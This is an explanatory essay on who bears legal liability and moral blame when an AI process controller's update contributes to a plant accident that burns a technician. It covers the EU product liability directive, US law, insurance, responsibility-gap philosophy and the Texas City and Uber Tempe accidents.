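Suppose the plant bought its AI controller in 2027 and starts using version 4 of the model in 2028. A fault then halves the flow of cooling water, so the condenser can handle only 5 tonnes of steam an hour instead of 10. Version 3 would have cut the steam flow, but version 4 raises it. The times and pressures are approximate, and all the plant's numbers are illustrative.

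| Minutes after the fault | Pressure | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 bar | The alarm sounds, and the operator starts checking what the AI is doing |
| 5 | 11.4 bar | The AI has raised the steam from 10 to 11 tonnes an hour |
| 10 | 13 bar | The safety system signals the steam shut-off valve to close, but the valve sticks open |
| 17 | 15 bar | The relief valve opens, and hot vapour burns a technician working near its outlet |
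| 18 | 15 bar | The operator sees that steam is still flowing and closes the control valve |

The operator lost the last eight minutes because the screen showed "trip activated" at minute 10. The message meant only that the safety system had sent its signal, not that the valve had closed. The operator believed the steam was off and turned to the cooling fault. The plant owner had also postponed the valve's yearly test by 14 months to avoid stopping production.

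The accident happened only because several things failed at once. Under version 3, the steam would have fallen to 9 tonnes and the pressure would have been about 13.8 bar when the operator closed the valve, so the relief valve would have stayed shut. The injury also would not have happened if the shut-off valve had worked or the operator had acted five minutes earlier.

### Software becomes a product

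The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces product liability rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products, even when the manufacturer was not careless. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May 2026.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) expressly treats software as a product. According to its preamble, this applies whether the software runs on a machine at the plant or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The directive does not cover services as such, except digital services that a product needs in order to work and that its manufacturer controls.

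A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public may expect or that the law requires. For the column's AI, four of the points that courts must consider or that the preamble explains are especially relevant:

- **Learning.** A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that this behaviour causes.
- **Inattention.** Foreseeable use includes the behaviour of a machine's user who loses concentration. The supplier therefore cannot assume a perfectly alert operator.
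- **Warnings.** A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A sentence in the manual about unusual cooling conditions would not rescue version 4.
- **Protective purpose.** If a product exists to prevent damage, its failure to do so counts towards a finding that it is defective. This applies to the shut-off valve.

Under the directive, a product is not defective solely because a better one exists, so version 3's better response would not by itself prove that version 4 is defective. The technician would have to argue that people are entitled to expect a controller not to add steam to a column that is losing its cooling.

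### Updates, components and old equipment

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. This defence fails if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. An AI supplier that can still send updates keeps that control, so it cannot defend itself by showing that the version it first sold was safe.

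Liability is less clear if the supplier releases a correction, version 4.1, and the accident happens during the 44 days the plant spends on shadow running and a trial before installing it. According to the preamble, a manufacturer should not be liable for a missing security update if it supplied one and the owner failed to install it. The supplier could argue that the same reasoning covers version 4.1. But the plant was following a sensible procedure, and version 4 was already defective when the supplier released it. The plant can protect itself by switching off the faulty version while it tests the correction.

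The date of sale can also change which rules apply. If the plant had bought the AI in 2025, version 3 would fall under the 1985 rules, and people disputed whether those rules covered software at all (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Version 4 would bring the product under the new rules only if it amounted to a substantial modification, because the law treats a substantially modified product as new from the day of the change. A supplier that wanted to stay under the old rules could therefore argue that its improved model had changed very little.

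If a manufacturer builds a defective part into its product, the injured person can claim from both the manufacturer and the maker of the part. An integrator that substantially modifies the column without the original maker's involvement becomes the manufacturer of the modified column, but it can avoid liability for parts its work did not affect. A firm that only repairs equipment does not become a manufacturer.

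Product liability claims normally expire ten years after a product reaches the market, even if the injured person has had no reason to make one. Industrial control equipment often stays in service longer than that. If the shut-off valve were 12 years old, a product liability claim against its maker would come too late.

### Proving that the model was at fault

The technician has to prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them. This would be very difficult without the supplier's test records. Once the technician has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence and can require it to present that evidence in an understandable form. The court must also protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees the documents.

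The directive then allows several shortcuts, all of which the defendant may rebut. A court presumes a defect if:

- the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use.

If the technician establishes a defect and the injury is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the injury. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the technician only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity and adds that a claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works.

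These rules would help in the forklift case that Ståhl and Romani imagine, where no record shows what failed. If the forklift had hit someone, the victim could have claimed against its manufacturer without identifying the faulty part, because the manufacturer is liable for the components it builds in. A brake that does not respond to a person in plain view might also count as an obvious malfunction.

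Missing logs help a claimant only in some cases. A court presumes a defect if the law requires a product to keep logs and the product cannot do so. But the column's controller may not be high-risk under the AI Act, and then the Act's logging duty would not apply. A court also cannot penalise a supplier for withholding a log that never existed.

Even if there is a log, the company that holds it may not be a defendant in the product claim. The plant owner owns the DCS record, which shows when the AI raised the steam, when the safety system sent its signal and what the operator saw. The directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties, so the technician's access depends on national law. A supplier trying to show that the plant altered the settings could have the same difficulty.

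### The technician's claims

The next table sets out the possible claims and the evidence for each.

| Party | Basis of the claim | Evidence needed | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supplier | Product liability, because version 4 raised the steam | Setpoint log, test records, simulations of versions 3 and 4 | The plant used the model outside its stated limits |
| Integrator | Product liability if it supplied the screen software; otherwise negligence | Screen program, specification, acceptance tests | The owner specified the message |
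| Valve maker | Product liability if a design or manufacturing fault made the valve stick | Inspection of the valve, reports on others from the same series | The valve stuck because nobody tested it |
| Maintenance contractor | Negligence under national law | Work orders, test results | The owner postponed the test |
| Plant owner | Workers' compensation or social insurance; in some countries, negligence | Decision to delay the test, hazard review, work permit for the technician | National law bars a lawsuit against the employer |
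| Operator | Negligence, though the employer usually answers for an employee's mistakes | Timeline, screen recordings, training records | The screen showed that the trip had worked |

The claim against the AI supplier looks strong because a simulation can compare the two versions under the same cooling fault, stuck valve and operator response. The supplier may reply that the operator would have acted differently with version 3. That is possible, but the misleading message would have appeared with either version.

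The postponed test is weak evidence that the delay caused the accident, because an earlier test might have found nothing wrong. The trip develops a hidden fault about once in 50 years. Twelve months after a test, the chance that it has one is about 2 per cent, and after 26 months it is about 4 per cent, so the delay roughly doubled the risk. If corrosion on the valve showed how long it had been stuck, an inspection could establish whether a test after 12 months would have found the fault.

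The operator's delay does not reduce what the AI supplier owes the technician, because under the directive a manufacturer remains fully liable when a third party's action or omission contributes to the damage. If the vapour had burned the operator instead, a court could reduce the compensation if it found the operator partly at fault. The supplier would then have a financial reason to emphasise the operator's mistake.

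If several companies are liable under the directive, the technician can collect the full amount from any of them. Suppose the damages are €600,000 and the AI supplier pays them all. If a court later holds the valve maker responsible for 40 per cent, the supplier can seek €240,000 from it. If the valve maker is bankrupt, the supplier bears that share too. No contract can limit what these companies owe the technician, but a contract can affect how they divide the bill. For instance, a manufacturer may agree not to seek repayment from a small firm that supplies its software.

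### Losses that the plant owner has to bear

Only people, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive. It does not cover damage to the defective product itself, damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes, loss of data used for professional purposes, or purely financial losses. It therefore does not cover most of the cost of the column's accident.

| Loss | Illustrative cost | Covered by the directive |
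|---|---|---|
| Technician's injuries and lost income | €600,000 | Yes |
| Damage to the technician's own car | €10,000 | Yes |
| Repairs to the column | €500,000 | No |
| Contaminated product in a storage tank | €200,000 | No |
| Two weeks of lost production | €3,000,000 | No |

Only about 14 per cent of the total qualifies. The owner has to recover the remaining €3.7 million through contracts, insurance or ordinary national liability law. If the AI supplier's contract validly limits its liability to one year's fee of €100,000, the owner will recover less than 3 per cent of its own loss from the supplier.

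The case for leaving these losses to contracts is that the owner chose the AI, knows what an hour of lost production costs, and can buy insurance or accept more risk in return for a lower price. Contracts work poorly for a small plant that has to accept standard terms. They also mean a supplier may pay very little when its model repeatedly damages equipment without injuring anyone.

### National laws and the withdrawn AI directive

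The 27 EU countries have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

Germany has since adopted the directive. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October and published it on 27 October, Januschewsky reports. Austria had only a ministry's draft, and by 4 December its government had not sent a bill to parliament. Delay matters to injured people because a directive generally cannot impose duties on a private company until a country adopts it. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they may not be able to supply every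 missing rule.

National laws will still differ after the deadline, for example on the development risk defence, which protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the supplier knew. Reed Smith reports that Germany is keeping this defence, with an exception for genetic engineering, while Finland continues to exclude it. In the column case, the defence should fail in either country, because a simulated cooling fault would have revealed version 4's behaviour.

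The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including those against companies that use AI, and would have covered losses suffered by companies as well as people. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

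Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the Omnibus, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But the AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI, and does not itself set out who compensates an injured person. The new product liability rules better address the Socialists' and Greens' demand, although they do not cover the plant owner's losses or claims that the owner used the AI carelessly. Harm during testing is also in dispute, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links this dispute to recent incidents with AI agents.

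### The same accident in the United States

An injured American worker normally turns first to workers' compensation. It pays medical costs and part of the lost wages regardless of fault, and in exchange the worker generally cannot sue the employer for negligence. Exceptions include intentional harm, and Texas lets private employers opt out. The worker can still sue other companies, such as the AI supplier, the integrator or the valve maker. If that lawsuit succeeds, the employer's insurer can usually reclaim some or all of what it paid.

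The plant owner may therefore pay little for postponing the valve test beyond higher premiums and any regulatory fines, while outside companies face the larger claim. Some European systems have a similar effect. German accident insurance, for example, largely protects employers from lawsuits by their own workers, and a social insurer that has paid the technician can take over the claim against the manufacturer.

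American product liability is mostly state law. In many states, a claimant who alleges a bad design must show that a reasonable alternative existed. Version 3 would be useful evidence, because the supplier had already sold a model that cut the steam. US law is less settled than EU law on whether software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the chatbot app Character.AI to proceed, but that ruling concerned a consumer app and does not settle how the law treats an industrial controller.

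American courts also give the parties broad access to evidence before trial, including documents from companies that are not defendants. The technician could therefore demand the plant's DCS log even if workers' compensation law barred a lawsuit against the plant. The owner may be able to claim for damage to other equipment, a claim the EU directive excludes, but generally not for the defective product itself or for lost production alone.

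### Insurance

Several kinds of insurance could apply to the accident. Workers' compensation or social insurance covers the technician, property insurance may cover the column and the lost production, and the suppliers' liability policies may cover claims against them. These can still leave gaps in coverage. For instance, a cyber policy often excludes bodily injury, and a policy for professional mistakes may cover a customer's financial loss but not a burn.

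Reed Smith advises companies to review their product liability, cyber and technology insurance policies against the wider EU rules. A German notice to insurance brokers, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), also warns businesses of new risks and gaps in cover. Brokers and law firms earn money from such reviews, but there is good reason to do one for the column, because its AI supplier may hold a policy written for software that could only lose data.

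Some insurers have begun to name AI in their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. An AI agent built on a language model could fall within such an exclusion if it caused an injury. The column's controller probably would not, because it produces setpoints, not text or images. Whether the exclusion applies therefore depends on the type of model, even though a wrong setpoint is just as dangerous from either type.

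Others sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025, Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that covers losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. To use such a policy for the column, the owner and insurer would have to agree on how to measure performance. Average steam use would be a poor measure, since version 4 could save steam all year and still fail during a cooling fault.

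### Whether anyone deserves the blame

Compensation, unlike blame, does not require anyone to have done wrong. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People are normally responsible for a machine if they know how it will behave and can control it. When a machine changes its behaviour through learning, its maker and user may be unable to predict or control it, so it would be unjust to hold them responsible for what it does. Matthias thought society had to either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

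Nobody chose a rule that made version 4 raise the column's steam when cooling failed, but people chose to train it, release it and connect it to the steam setpoint. They also knew that learned models can behave unexpectedly, which is why the plant had limits and a separate trip. If the supplier or integrator skipped the cooling tests, they failed to take ordinary care. Matthias's argument is stronger if they tested thoroughly and the fault lay in a combination of conditions that no competent engineer would have thought to try.

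Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that an automated system usually acts in collaboration with people who set its goals, supervise it and can change it, so responsibility stays with them. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that the ways people hold one another responsible are flexible enough to deal with the new technology. These arguments work well for decisions about the column as a whole, but are less helpful when six parties each made a small, defensible choice and nobody saw how the choices would combine.

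Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci took a middle position in 2021. They divided the problem into four gaps, which have organisational and legal causes as well as technical ones:

| Gap | Meaning | On the column |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Nobody meets the conditions for fair blame | Everyone tested carefully, but an unforeseeable combination caused harm |
| Moral accountability | People cannot explain their own part in what happened | The operator cannot say why the AI raised the steam |
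| Public accountability | Institutions cannot explain the event to the public | The owner has no access to the supplier's test records |
| Active responsibility | People do not know or cannot fulfil their duty to prevent harm | Nobody knows who must check that a tripped valve has closed |

Dividing the gap this way is more useful to a plant than treating it as a single gap, because the parts need different remedies. A better log helps explain an accident but does not make anyone culpable for it. Clearly assigning the valve check would help before an accident.

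The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for the human operator of an automated system who is wrongly blamed for an accident. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, the operator protects the technology and the company behind it by absorbing the blame. One of her cases was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a light led operators to believe that a relief valve had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, a flaw the column's screen shares.

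Elish used case studies, which show how blame can shift to an operator but not how often it does. Two well-documented accidents allow a closer look, though neither involved AI controlling a plant.

### Texas City and Tempe

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers using ordinary control equipment overfilled a distillation column while restarting it. The level instrument wrongly showed the liquid falling, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound. Liquid flowed out through the relief system, escaped from a stack open to the air, and formed a vapour cloud that ignited.

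BP's interim report, published two months later, emphasised mistakes by operators and supervisors, and the company dismissed or disciplined several of them. In 2007, the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, found organisational and safety failings at all levels of BP, including cost-cutting, poor maintenance, inadequate training and badly designed displays. Some operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row.

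The early blame fits Elish's crumple zone pattern, although the operators did depart from procedures. The later inquiry shows that such blame need not be permanent. Investigators could trace the accident to decisions made far from the control room because they had the authority to obtain records and spent two years on the work. The accident involved no machine learning, so the difficulty of assigning responsibility among many people existed long before AI.

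On 18 March 2018, a test car driven by Uber's software killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its software was driving, and relied on the supervisor in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, who was looking at a phone.

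The US National Transportation Safety Board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of supervisors and lack of measures against complacency. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Vasquez is an imperfect example of someone with little control, because she could have braked and her job was to watch the road. But Uber designed that job, and Bainbridge had warned 35 years before the crash that people cannot keep watching closely when almost nothing happens. Uber was also at fault, yet prosecutors charged only Vasquez, which supports Elish's concern even though Vasquez had done something wrong.

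The operator in the column's accident has a better defence than Vasquez, because the operator was paying attention, responded to the alarm and believed a message from the safety system reporting success. Ståhl and Romani argue that accountability must rest with those who design, make and deploy AI, not with workers. That is largely right for this accident, because other people decided on the model and the message, and postponed the test. This argument would not excuse an operator who had knowingly disabled the trip. An inquiry that stopped at the late override would identify a true cause of the injury but leave the same message on the screen for the next shift.
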